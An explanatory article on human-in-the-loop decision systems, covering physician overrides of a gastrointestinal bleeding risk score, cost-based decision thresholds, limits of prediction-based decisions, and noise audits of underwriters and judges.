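# Human-in-the-loop decision systems: when human judgement adds context to automated predictions and when it adds noise

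## What a human-in-the-loop decision system is

A human-in-the-loop decision system combines a statistical or machine-learning model with a person who can change the result. The model uses recorded data about a case to predict something not yet known, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date, a borrower will repay, or a patient will get worse. A reviewer then looks at the case, usually with the prediction in view, and takes either the action it supports or a different one. Many courts decide bail this way, and hospitals, employers, lenders and child protection agencies use similar systems.

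Keeping a human reviewer is useful when she knows something relevant that is missing from the data. But people also treat similar cases differently for reasons unrelated to the cases, which is an argument against keeping her. The same reviewer can add missing information and judge inconsistently, even within one afternoon.

Computer scientists also use "human-in-the-loop" for people who help train a model. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give the examples of an annotator who labels the training examples a learning system is most uncertain about and a manager who can override an algorithmic hiring recommendation. The annotator's work shapes the model, while the manager decides what happens to a particular applicant. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, would give the two kinds of system different names. They reserve "human-in-the-loop"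 for systems in which the software decides and people supply labels, corrections or advice, as when users flag unsuitable videos but a recommender still picks what to show. A physician who prescribes oral steroids to a diabetic patient, gets a software warning and then makes the decision herself is, in their terms, working with AI in the loop. Lawyers and companies mostly still call her the human in the loop. A wrong label can distort the model's predictions for every later patient, while a wrong override affects only one.

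### One patient, from record to outcome

In emergency medicine, for example, physicians must decide whether a patient with acute gastrointestinal bleeding (bleeding in the gut) needs a hospital bed. A specialist could settle the question by passing a camera into the gut, but this is invasive and costly, especially at short notice. Many physicians therefore start with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a points system that dates from 2000. The review *Risk stratification and scoring systems in upper and lower gastrointestinal bleeding* reports that the score is based on data from 1,748 patients in the United Kingdom. *Comparative performance of pre- and post-endoscopic risk scores for outcome prediction* notes that it remains the most widely used score for finding low-risk patients. The score is a very simple model, but the system around it has all the parts of a more elaborate one.

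The score starts with nine recorded inputs: four measurements, four yes-or-no facts about the patient, and the patient's sex, which affects how many points a given haemoglobin level earns. The example below uses an invented patient, a 61-year-old man with black stools, and takes its points from the scoring table in *A Review of Risk Scores within Upper Gastrointestinal Bleeding*.

| Input | The man's value | Points |
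|---|---|---|
| Pulse | 92 per minute | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 118 mm Hg | 0 |
| Blood urea | 5.8 mmol/L | 0 |
| Haemoglobin (scale for men) | 134 g/L | 0 |
| Melaena (black stools from digested blood) | yes | 1 |
| Syncope (fainting) | no | 0 |
| Liver disease | no | 0 |
| Heart failure | no | 0 |
| Total | | 1 |

The scale runs from 0 to 23. With a haemoglobin of 115 and a urea of 8.4, the same man would have scored three more points for each, for a total of 7. The score does not use his age.

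The total is a rough prediction. It ranks him as low risk relative to other patients but doesn't give a probability. Turning it into a recommendation requires a rule. Under American and international guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home and have further tests later, so the recommendation for this man is discharge. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright makes the same distinction for bail courts, where an algorithm can give the judge a prediction alone or add an explicit recommendation.

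The physician then talks to the patient and learns that he takes a blood thinner. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023), the source of this example, points out that these drugs make severe bleeding more likely, that the score has no input for them, and that a patient who has had little contact with the health system may have no record of taking them. The physician decides to admit him, and this decision is an override because it departs from the recommendation. The override is consistent with *Evaluation and treatment of gastrointestinal bleeding in patients taking anticoagulants*, which tells emergency physicians to weigh the score together with the patient's clinical state, the objective findings and local standards of care.

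The last part is the outcome, which needs careful definition. Alur and colleagues count an adverse outcome if the patient needs an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding while in hospital, dies within 30 days, or goes home and returns as an inpatient within 30 days. Without the last criterion, most patients whom a physician wrongly sent home would count as successes. In the hospitals they studied, the emergency physician decides on admission and a gastrointestinal specialist usually decides afterwards on urgent treatment, so admitting a patient does not by itself produce the event that would justify admitting him. Bail decisions lack this safeguard because a defendant who stays in jail cannot miss a court date, and nobody finds out whether he would have.

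Newer software automates the early steps. MDedge, a medical news outlet, describes machine-learning software that reads the patient's electronic record and gives the clinician a risk score and a recommendation. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Yale New Haven Health creates Epic application*, Yale New Haven Health has built a model of this kind into Epic, its record system. The model uses symptoms, laboratory results and medical history. Such models can use far more than nine facts. *Machine learning in the assessment and management of acute gastrointestinal bleeding* (Nigam, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) summarises a systematic review of models with between four and fifty variables. Nigam and colleagues want the models to support the clinician's judgement, not replace it.

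### Who decides, who approves, who never sees the case

A hospital could give the physician quite different jobs in this sequence.

In the loosest arrangement, the person makes the decision and treats the automated score as one piece of information among several. If the computers went down, the person would carry on without it. Natarajan and colleagues use much the same test, which is whether the process would exist without the AI.

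Alternatively, the software decides and she must approve, for example by signing discharge papers that are already prepared. Companies that use AI agents (software that carries out tasks by itself) have adopted the same pattern. TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* reports that the human-in-the-loop rules at Cognizant, a technology services firm, require a person to sign off on any transaction that an agent initiates.

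Baum and Laux distinguish a "gate", which is a required approval, from a "switch", which is a power to stop or change something that otherwise goes ahead. The two can look alike on an ordinary day. But suppose a system recommends discharging a patient, and a cardiac arrest calls the reviewing physician away for an hour. With a gate, the patient waits for the physician's approval, whereas a switch lets him go home once the time for objections runs out. A well-known scale of automation levels puts approval and timed veto next to each other, at levels five and six, and Baum and Laux object that this hides a difference in kind.

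If being in the loop means that a decision can't take effect until a person acts, then a physician who decides with a score in view and one who must sign the software's decision are both in the loop. But the first has to work out what should happen to the patient, while the second only has to find a reason to stop what the software has already decided. If the second physician is tired, she can sign with hardly any review.

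In the remaining arrangement, called deferral, the software decides most cases and passes the rest to a person. A hospital might let the software discharge everyone who scores 0 or 1, admit everyone above 7 and refer the patients in between to a physician. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes such designs from those in which people can override any recommendation. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) studies a related design for content moderation, where the aim is to automate many decisions rather than assist with each one.

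Under deferral, the man with the blood thinner goes home because he scores 1, and nobody asks him about his medicines. A deferral rule uses only the recorded data. It can identify patients whose risk is unclear from that data, but they may not be the patients a physician would learn something new about.

Writers on governance often classify these arrangements by preposition. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person in the loop, who approves each decision, from a person on the loop, who monitors and steps in for exceptions, and a person over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Under deferral, the physician is in the loop for the patients the system refers to her and on or over the loop for the rest, if she has any role in their cases.

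None of these positions guarantees that the person in it contributes anything. Dan Leiva, who runs an AI advisory firm, complained to TechTarget that companies announce a human in the loop and then don't give that person the authority to say that something is wrong. Baum and Laux similarly point out that someone who clicks "approve" on every case without thinking fits the definition of a human in the loop but oversees nothing. This is one reason legal duties of review cannot stop at requiring someone to be present.

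### What the reviewer may bring

*Private information* means facts about a case that are available to the reviewer but not to the model. The blood thinner is an example, but this depends on the model's inputs. If the software had access to the medication list, the drug would no longer be private information for patients whose lists are complete. What the physician notices when she examines the man, or in how he describes his symptoms, is harder to record in a database.

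Her judgement can also go wrong in two ways that call for different remedies. *Bias* is average error in one direction. If she overrates the danger of bleeding in general, she will admit too many patients of every sort, and a colleague who knows this can correct for it. *Noise* is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. Two physicians might examine the man and both learn about the blood thinner, yet one admits him and the other sends him home. Or one physician might admit him at the end of a night shift when she would have sent him home at ten in the morning. Noise has no direction to correct for, and a single decision never reveals it, so measuring it takes repeated judgements of the same cases. If only one physician asked about medicines, part of the disagreement comes from private information and is not noise.

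*Complementarity* means that a person and a model do better together than either does alone. For example, a physician who follows a model's score for most patients, but departs from it for a man on a blood thinner, might make fewer mistakes than either she or the model would alone. A hospital can't establish complementarity just by showing that its physicians improved once they had the score, because the score alone might have done better still.

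### When an override helps

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, put the question for bail judges: do overrides add valuable private information, or do they bring back human biases and mistakes? Alur and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, give it a form that fits on two lines. In slightly simplified notation:

Y = f(X, U) + ε₁

Ŷ = g(X, U) + ε₂

Y is the outcome and Ŷ is the physician's judgement of it. X is the recorded data and U is her private information. The functions f and g describe how the facts affect the outcome and her judgement, respectively. ε₁ is unforeseeable chance in the outcome, and ε₂ is variation in her judgement unrelated to the patient. Her judgement can add information to the recorded data only if U appears in both equations. In this case, the blood thinner must change the risk of bleeding, and she must react to it. If she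 reacts to something irrelevant, such as the man's nervous manner, or never asks about his medicines, her departures from the recommendation add no information about who will bleed.

Suppose 100 patients have identical recorded data and a score of 1, and two of them will have an adverse outcome. The guideline sends all 100 home and misses both. A physician overrides it and admits ten. If her choice depends only on who was on duty and how the night had gone, she will catch an average of 0.2 of the two, or one for every 49 patients she admits unnecessarily. If she instead admits the ten who take blood thinners, and both at-risk patients are among them, she catches both with eight unnecessary admissions. The override rate is 10% in both cases, so the rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer's overrides are useful or arbitrary.

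Useful context can include the consequences of an outcome as well as its likelihood. If the man lives alone, two hours from the nearest hospital, he is no more likely to bleed, but a bleed at home would be more dangerous. A physician who admits him for that reason is using relevant information, but an analyst who checked her override only against later bleeding would find no benefit in it. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their framework concerns accuracy and that a hospital may have other aims, such as fairness.

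The same reviewer can make both informed and arbitrary decisions. A physician may rightly keep two patients because they take blood thinners, and in the same month send home three patients with a score of 9 because of impressions she would not have had a day later. If all three come back bleeding, her patients would have done better on balance had she followed the score, even though she had relevant information about the first two that it lacked.

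## Why a prediction is not yet a decision

Suppose a model correctly estimates that a patient with gastrointestinal bleeding has a 15% chance of a serious complication, meaning that 15 of every 100 patients like him will have one. The physician still can't tell from this whether to admit him. She also has to know how bad it is to fill a bed with a patient who would have been fine at home, and how much worse it is to send home a patient who then has the complication.

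### The decision threshold

Write p for the probability of the complication, C_FP for the cost of acting needlessly (a false positive) and C_FN for the cost of failing to act when the patient needed it (a false negative). If the hospital admits the patient, it pays C_FP whenever he would have been fine, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it sends him home, its expected cost is p × C_FN. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule for such choices, which is to take the option with the lowest expected cost. The hospital should therefore admit him when

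(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

or, solving for p, when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so they can be measured in any common unit. The formula assumes that correct decisions have zero cost, or equivalently that each cost measures how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one.

Here is the patient at 15% under two views of the costs:

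| | Costs of 1 and 9 | Costs of 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10% | 20% |
| Expected cost of admitting him | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Expected cost of sending him home | 1.35 | 0.60 |
| Better decision | admit | send home |

Two physicians could reach these opposite decisions while agreeing about every medical fact.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out how bad a given threshold assumes one error to be relative to the other. A threshold of 50% implies that the two errors are equally bad, so a hospital that used it would be treating a missed bleed as no worse than a wasted bed. Much machine-learning software uses 50% by default, but scikit-learn's documentation page *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* warns that this is most likely not the best choice for the task at hand.

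Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that thresholds can come from budgets as well as from weighing the harms of different errors. A hospital with 20 beds and 100 patients might admit the 20 at highest risk, which sets the threshold at the twentieth patient's risk. If that is 30%, the hospital is acting as though a missed complication were just over twice as bad as a needless admission, though possibly nobody there believes this. Liu and colleagues also report that a widely circulated table turns scores on the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool for American bail courts, into recommendations, but that it is unclear how anyone arrived at its cut-offs.

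### When a forecast is enough

So far we have treated p as a fixed fact about the patient and asked only what to do about it. But some actions are worth taking only because they change the probability. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference with two decisions about rain. A policymaker who is considering a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. Another, who sees clouds on the way to work and is deciding whether to take an umbrella, only needs to know how likely rain is.

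They express this with a derivative. Let π be the payoff, X₀ the action and Y the outcome. Then the value of doing slightly more of the action is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the direct value of the action, which depends on what Y turns out to be, so estimating it requires a prediction. The second term is the action's effect on the outcome, multiplied by how much the outcome matters, so estimating it requires causal evidence. The second term is zero for an umbrella, which doesn't affect rain, and the first is zero for a rain dance, which has no direct payoff. Kleinberg and colleagues call decisions of the umbrella type prediction policy problems, and argue that they are common and that economists have neglected them.

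"Prediction Policy Problems" uses hip and knee replacement as its main example. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. The paper's model uses insurance claims from 98,090 older Americans who had the operation in 2010 to predict who would die between one and twelve months later. It leaves out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them, and the task would then no longer be purely one of prediction. Of all patients, 4.2% died in that period, compared with 24.2% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. In a simulation for the whole of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, giving that tenth's operations to other eligible patients at ordinary risk would avert 10,512 futile operations a year. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year.

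*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) disputes that even this is an umbrella problem. The model predicts who will die, but the calculation treats all patients with the same predicted risk as though they would benefit equally from a new joint, and nobody asks the patients whether they would take the gamble. Kleinberg and colleagues had partly anticipated the first point by checking whether signs of need, such as physician visits for joint pain, physical therapy and joint injections, varied with predicted mortality. They found no significant variation, which is some reassurance, though these signs only indirectly measure how much a patient would gain. The second point still stands, because for every futile operation averted, almost four patients would wait longer as a result of a wrong prediction about them, and the model cannot determine whether that is acceptable.

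Wang and colleagues go further, saying they have found no real problem where the best intervention can be identified without causal modelling. This seems right about the *best* intervention, but a forecast can be enough for a narrower choice if the decision-maker already knows what the action does. For example, a judge choosing between release and jail knows that jail prevents a missed court date, so for that purpose she only needs to predict what the defendant would do if released. If she can also choose supervision or higher bail, she needs to know the effects of each. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that higher bail can make reoffending more likely and that reminding defendants of their court dates reduces the number who miss them, neither of which she could learn from a risk score.

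### The asthma patients

A prediction can be accurate and still answer the wrong question. In the mid-1990s, a group of American institutions tested whether machine learning could identify pneumonia patients at high risk of death, so that they could be admitted to hospital and the rest treated as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing.) The researchers nevertheless refused to use the networks on patients, because a different model, made of readable rules, included a rule that asthma *lowered* a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

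Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than the others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. The low risk score was therefore a correct forecast under existing practice. But a hospital that used the score to choose whom to admit would have withdrawn the intensive care that helped keep these patients' risk low.

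Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatic patients die when they get intensive care and 25% would die at home. A hospital that discharges patients with a predicted risk below 10% would send these patients home, because their predicted risk is 5%. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the model estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome for patients with recorded data X under whatever care they received. But the hospital needs E[Y(0) | X], the average outcome for those patients if it doesn't act.

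More accurate methods don't remove the problem. Caruana and colleagues trained a newer type of model on data from the original study, which covered 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't expose the error, since those patients had received the same care. But the newer model shows each input's contribution as a separate graph, so an expert can spot the asthma effect and delete or redraw it. Caruana and colleagues suspect a similar explanation for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana (2022) remarks that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer, presumably because an insurer wants to forecast deaths under the usual care.

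A physician who overrode this model for an asthmatic patient would only need to know why asthmatics in the record had done so well. She wouldn't need private information about him, because his asthma is in the record. If an analyst scored her override against the historical deaths, it would look like a mistake.

### What the prediction leaves to the reviewer

To train a model, an institution needs a recorded outcome, or label, but it often has no record of the outcome it cares about. Optum's ImpactPro, for example, helps select patients for extra care. The aim is to find those with the greatest medical need, but Wang and colleagues note that the model predicts healthcare costs, which are a poor substitute partly because people have unequal access to care. A sick patient who rarely gets to see a doctor has low healthcare costs. Liu and colleagues think it would be wrong to attribute the use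 of such substitutes to naivety, since hospitals collect much of their data for billing.

Even when the label is close to what the court wants to prevent, the choice of label can decide the case. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) used data on 47,141 felony defendants whom American courts had released before trial. Of these, 15.0% were rearrested, 20.3% missed court, and 29.8% did either or both. If a court set its threshold at 20%, the average defendant would fall below it when "risk" means rearrest and well above it when "risk" means any violation. Rearrest is itself only a proxy for crime, and it depends on where the police look.

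Other aims are missing from the label. A company that hires salespeople by predicted sales will ignore whether they are rude to customers. When Covid vaccines were scarce, the United States gave healthcare workers early access, and Wang and colleagues argue that this was partly because they deserved it for the danger they had accepted. Ranking people by their risk of death would have ignored that reason. Green and Chen point out that procedural justice requires decisions to be consistent and correctable as well as accurate. Some reasons for wanting a human reviewer, such as dignity and accountability, have little to do with prediction.

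Nor does a risk score show who would benefit from the action. Wang and colleagues give the example of two students with the same high risk of dropping out, one because he is failing his courses and the other because he is moving to another city. Tutoring might keep the first. Liu and colleagues contrast a rule that acts on baseline risk with one that acts on the expected effect of acting:

- act if E[Y(0) | X] > t
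- act if E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X] > t

Y(1) is the outcome with the action, Y(0) the outcome without it, and t the threshold. The second rule is for desirable outcomes; for a harm, the relevant quantity is how much the action reduces it. Suppose that admission would cut one patient's risk of a fatal bleed from 40% to 38%, and another's from 20% to 8%. The second patient has more to gain despite being at lower risk. If a bed costs 1 unit and a fatal bleed counts as a loss of 10, admitting the first patient prevents an expected loss of 0.2 and admitting the second prevents 1.2, so only the second admission justifies the cost of the bed. Liu and colleagues accept that an institution may have good reasons to put the neediest people first anyway, but want it to make that choice openly.

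For a time, Cook County, Illinois, recommended supervised release, which there means electronic monitoring, according to each defendant's predicted risk if released without it. That prediction does not measure how much supervision would change the risk. Evidence on whether supervision reduces reoffending is mixed, and closer surveillance can also reveal more technical violations.

Finally, the population may have changed since the model's developers collected their data, or may never have matched it. Wang and colleagues report that in some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind the tool, so courts following its thresholds detain too many people. Reforms can also make a model overstate risk. If a county starts sending court reminders, a model trained on earlier defendants will overstate the risk for current ones.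 Some critics call these "zombie predictions". In medicine, the software company Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but a later study of the model in use found 0.63. According to Liu and colleagues, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

Reviewers can fill some of these gaps more easily than others. A tutor can ask a student whether he is moving away. But a judge who sees one defendant at a time is unlikely to notice that the risk scores in her county are ten times too high. Even if she hears about it, she and her colleagues will probably each correct for it by a different amount, so it would be better to fix the model. The same is true of a bad label, which distorts every patient's ranking and which no physician can detect from a single case.

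### The case against deciding by prediction

Wang and colleagues think that gaps like these can defeat the case for basing decisions on predictions at all. They criticize "predictive optimization", which means using machine learning to predict someone's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 examples, and chose eight with especially serious consequences, including systems for bail, child protection, hiring and credit. They tested each system against seven objections. Three are the gap between prediction and intervention, the mismatch between label and aim, and changes in the population. The other four are that social outcomes are hard to predict by any method, that errors fall unequally on different groups, that people can't effectively contest the decisions, and that people will learn to game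 the score.

They found some evidence for all 56 combinations of system and objection, but classed it as partial or circumstantial in 34. They attribute this partly to secretive developers and a shortage of research.

Wang and colleagues' central argument is that fixing the seven flaws would remove what made prediction attractive. A lender that wants to know how its loan terms affect repayment has to run experiments and wait years for the results. An agency that wants people to be able to challenge its decisions has to explain the model to them, check their data and pay staff to hear appeals. Either change would improve the system, but it would no longer be the cheap, ready-made product that the developer advertised. They conclude that the burden of proof should move from campaigners to developers, who would have to show that a system avoids these problems before anyone uses it.

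In their 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues call predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the journal version, they say instead that the concerns cause it to "fail on its own terms". This is easier to defend because it requires showing only that developers fall short of their own claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Calling the practice illegitimate requires a theory of who may exercise power over whom. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions tend to invoke legitimacy without engaging with the political philosophy about it.

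The main reply is that the human alternative must face the same test. Liu and colleagues borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an institution would do without a model, which is usually to rely on fixed categories, staff discretion or both. A judge with no risk score still has to predict. Like the model, she learns about arrests rather than crimes, and she never finds out what the people she jailed would have done if released. She may have no better idea than the model of who would benefit from supervision, and defendants can put on an act for her too. Her one clear advantage is that she can listen to an objection and change her mind.

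Wang and colleagues concede that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, and that a predictive system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. But they argue that institutions have alternatives besides an unaided official. An institution could use simple published categories, such as age bands for vaccines, or hold a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. It could also tackle the underlying problem, for instance by helping defendants get to court. These options have faults too. Liu and colleagues cite a study which found that priority categories for housing vouchers loosely mixed local ties, health needs and old ideas about the deserving poor.

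The reply answers anyone who treats the flaws of models as a reason to trust unaided judgement, but it doesn't show that a model should be used because it predicts well. Deciding that requires comparing the results of whole systems, including the people in them. Those results vary. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by seven percentage points, whereas an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout found weak effects or none. For bail, some of the best evidence comes from comparing judges at equal release rates.

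### Disagreeing about the risk and disagreeing about the threshold

The software recommends discharging the patient whose predicted risk is 15%, because the hospital has set its threshold at 20%, but the physician admits him. The hospital's records would show the same override for either of two reasons. She may think that his real risk is 25%, because he takes a blood thinner that the record doesn't mention. Or she may accept the 15% but think that a missed complication is nine times as bad as a needless admission, not four times as the hospital assumes.

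If the disagreement is about risk, outcomes can help settle it. Suppose she admits 100 patients whose risk the model estimates at 15%, and 25 of them have the complication. Then she had information that was missing from the model, and her overrides were right even by the hospital's own costs, which are 1 for a needless admission and 4 for a missed complication. The 75 needless admissions cost 75, while sending everyone home would have cost 25 × 4 = 100. This check only works if admission doesn't itself prevent the complication. It fails for defendants held in jail because jail can prevent the outcome being predicted.

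Now suppose that 15 of the 100 patients have the complication, as the model predicted. Her overrides then contained no extra information about risk, but whether they were mistakes depends on how bad a missed complication is compared with a needless admission. Admitting all 100 meant 85 needless admissions, or 85 units of harm if each counts as 1. Sending them home would have caused 60 units by the hospital's values, which count a missed complication as 4, and 135 by hers, which count it as 9. She therefore wasted beds by the hospital's values but prevented more harm than she caused by her own. Data from more patients can't settle which of them is right, because they already agree on how many patients will have complications. An analyst who scores her on predictive accuracy will mark her down for a difference in values.

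A reviewer can also apply her own values inconsistently. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a person whose preferences differ from an algorithm's from a person who identifies her own preferences imperfectly. A physician who always admits at 10% risk is an example of the first. One who admits at 10% in the morning and at 25% by the end of a shift is adding noise, whatever her values are. Even if she were consistent, the hospital would still have to decide whether it agrees with her about how bad a missed bleed is.

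## How inconsistent human judgement is and how it is measured

Researchers usually measure inconsistency by having several people judge the same case, or by having one person judge it more than once. A hospital can't tell from its ordinary records whether a physician's threshold drifts over a shift, because no two of her patients are exactly alike. Similarly, a court can't learn much from one judge releasing more defendants than another if the two have ruled on different people.

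The book *Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy professor Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, brought this kind of research to a wide audience. Its central claim is that inconsistency is a source of error in its own right, and that an organisation can measure it without knowing the right answers.

### How bias and noise add up

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare bias to rifle shots that all land to one side of the bull's-eye, and noise to shots that scatter. The first of the book's two identities describes how bias and noise combine:

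mean squared error = bias² + noise²

An error here is a judgement minus the true value. Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. To see why the identity holds, take one case with true value T, judgements J and average judgement M:

average of (J − T)² = (M − T)² + average of (J − M)²

The terms on the right are bias² and noise². Expanding the left side also produces 2(M − T) times the average of (J − M), but that average is zero because deviations from a mean cancel out. With several cases, the bias has to be squared for each case before averaging, since otherwise a quote that was too high on one case would seem to offset one that was too low on another. Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* quotes Kahneman calling the equation "completely trivial" but extremely important, because it means that noise matters in the same way as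 bias.

The second identity divides up the noise among people who do the same job, which the book calls system noise:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

*Precision in the Face of Noise* gives an example from radiotherapy, where oncologists outline the area to treat. One oncologist may consistently draw larger areas than a colleague (level noise), or the two may react differently to particular types of tumour (pattern noise).

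### A small noise audit

In a noise audit, an organisation gives the same realistic cases to people who do interchangeable work, asks each for a precise figure and looks at how much the figures vary. Suppose three underwriters at an insurance company quote premiums for three clients, in thousands of dollars:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Underwriter's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 11 | 16 | 12 |
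| B | 10 | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| C | 11 | 16 | 21 | 16 |
| Case average | 10 | 14 | 18 | 14 |

First, we subtract the case average from each quote. The differences are −1, −3 and −2 for A; 0, +1 and −1 for B; and +1, +2 and +3 for C. The squares of these nine differences add up to 30, so their average, which is system noise², is 30/9 = 10/3.

A's quotes are on average 2 below the overall mean of 14, B's are equal to it and C's are 2 above. Level noise² is therefore (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 8/3. Subtracting these differences as well leaves +1, −1 and 0 for A; 0, +1 and −1 for B; and −1, 0 and +1 for C. The average of their squares is 6/9 = 2/3, which is pattern noise². The two add up to 8/3 + 2/3 = 10/3, as the identity requires.

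So far the company hasn't needed to know the correct premiums. If it later finds that each correct premium was 1 above the case average (11, 15 and 19), the bias is −1 and the mean squared error is 1 + 10/3 = 13/3. Adding 1 to every quote would remove the bias and reduce the error to 10/3. Removing level noise instead, for example by adding 2 to all of A's quotes and subtracting 2 from all of C's, would reduce the error to 5/3.

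The audit can show that judgements contain error, but not that they are accurate. If all three underwriters had quoted 5 for the first client, their quotes would have shown no noise but been far too low. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* attributes the same warning to Kahneman and his co-authors.

This audit also can't show whether pattern noise is stable or specific to the occasion, because each person quoted only once on each case. B's quote of 15 for case 2 is 1 higher than her general tendency would suggest. She may always be wary of that kind of client and would quote 15 again next month, which would make the difference stable pattern noise. Or she may have just read about a fraud and would normally have quoted 14, which would make it occasion noise. To find out which, B would have to quote on the same case again, preferably after she has forgotten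 her first answer.

Half the average squared difference between a person's first and second quotes for the same client estimates occasion noise². The average is halved because both quotes vary. Suppose a larger audit also had a pattern noise² of 2/3, and each underwriter's two quotes for the same client differed by 1. Occasion noise² would be 1/2, leaving 1/6 for the stable part of pattern noise². But if B quotes for every client on one gloomy morning, her mood will shift her whole average, and the company will mistake the shift for level noise.

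### Insurance premiums and prison sentences

Companies that run noise audits usually report a simpler figure. Collins explains in a blog post that the auditor divides the difference between two people's judgements by the average of the two, then averages the results over every pair of people. If one person says $200 and another says $400, the result for that pair is about 67%. For the nine pairs of quotes in the table above, the average is 19%.

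The best-known audit took place at an insurance company. In a 2018 interview excerpted on the blog Conversable Economist, Kahneman said that the company wrote realistic cases about insuring financial firms against fraud and had about 50 underwriters put a dollar value on them. Executives there expected two underwriters to differ by around 10%. *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021) reports that the median difference was 55% for underwriters and 43% for claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out. With a 55% difference, for example, one underwriter asks for $72,500 and another asks for $127,500. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 executives from various industries how much they expected expert judgements to vary, the median answer was also 10%.

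Kahneman gave slightly different figures in the interview, 50% for underwriters and 58% for adjusters, but all these numbers are far above 10%, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the main finding. He also said that the underwriters were "absolutely wasting their time" in assessing risk, but this doesn't follow, because how informative their quotes are depends on how much the clients differ as well as how much the underwriters do. In the worked example, the nine quotes have a total variance of 14, and real differences between the cases' averages account for 32/3 of it, or 76%. If an insurer's clients range from $10,000 to $1 million in premiums, its underwriters could differ by 50% and still tell small risks from large ones.

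Inconsistent judgements can come to light without an audit. In *Noise*, a magazine article that preceded the book, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues describe a longtime customer of a financial services firm who accidentally sent the same application to two of its offices, got very different quotes, and took the business to a competitor.

Sentencing researchers have used the same design with judges. The economist Arnold Kling's Econlib review of the book quotes its account of a 1977 survey in which William Austin and Thomas Williams asked 47 judges about the same cases. For one burglary, the recommended sentences ranged from 30 days in jail with a $100 fine to five years in prison. The book also describes 208 criminal judges who each recommended punishments for 16 fictional cases. They unanimously favoured prison in only three. In another case, the average recommendation was 1.1 years, but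 one judge proposed 15 years.

Such ranges are a poor measure of noise because they depend on the two most extreme people and tend to widen as more judges take part. One outlier among 47 judges is enough to produce a five-year sentence. The average difference between pairs of people, which the insurance audit used, doesn't have this problem.

Evidence from real sentences suggests that the variation also occurs outside surveys. In 1984 the United States Congress created a commission to set sentencing ranges that judges had to follow, and strategy+business reports that sentences then varied much less. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the ranges advisory, and the disparity doubled. Kahneman told Nesterak that noise returned roughly to its previous level and that judges were happier.

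### Asylum judges

Real decisions are harder to compare than survey answers because each judge sees different people, so researchers usually compare judges' overall rates. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* draws on half a million American asylum decisions since 1981, by 441 judges in 336 hearing locations. This averages over 1,000 decisions per judge, so a large difference in grant rates between two typical judges is unlikely to be due to chance. If a court assigns applicants to judges at random, the difference measures how much more generous one judge is than the other, which is called level noise.

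Comparing judges' grant rates does not reveal pattern noise. Two judges who would each grant asylum to 40 of the same 100 applicants might choose the same 40 people or two groups with nobody in common. In the second case, the outcome for 80 of the 100 applicants would depend on which judge they got.

"Judicial analytics" also measures how accurately an analyst can predict the decision before the judge has heard the case. Very high accuracy would suggest that the judge gives little weight to what happens at the hearing. Such a judge might be perfectly consistent and still ignore the applicant, so low noise isn't by itself a sign of careful review.

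### Doctors who read the same case

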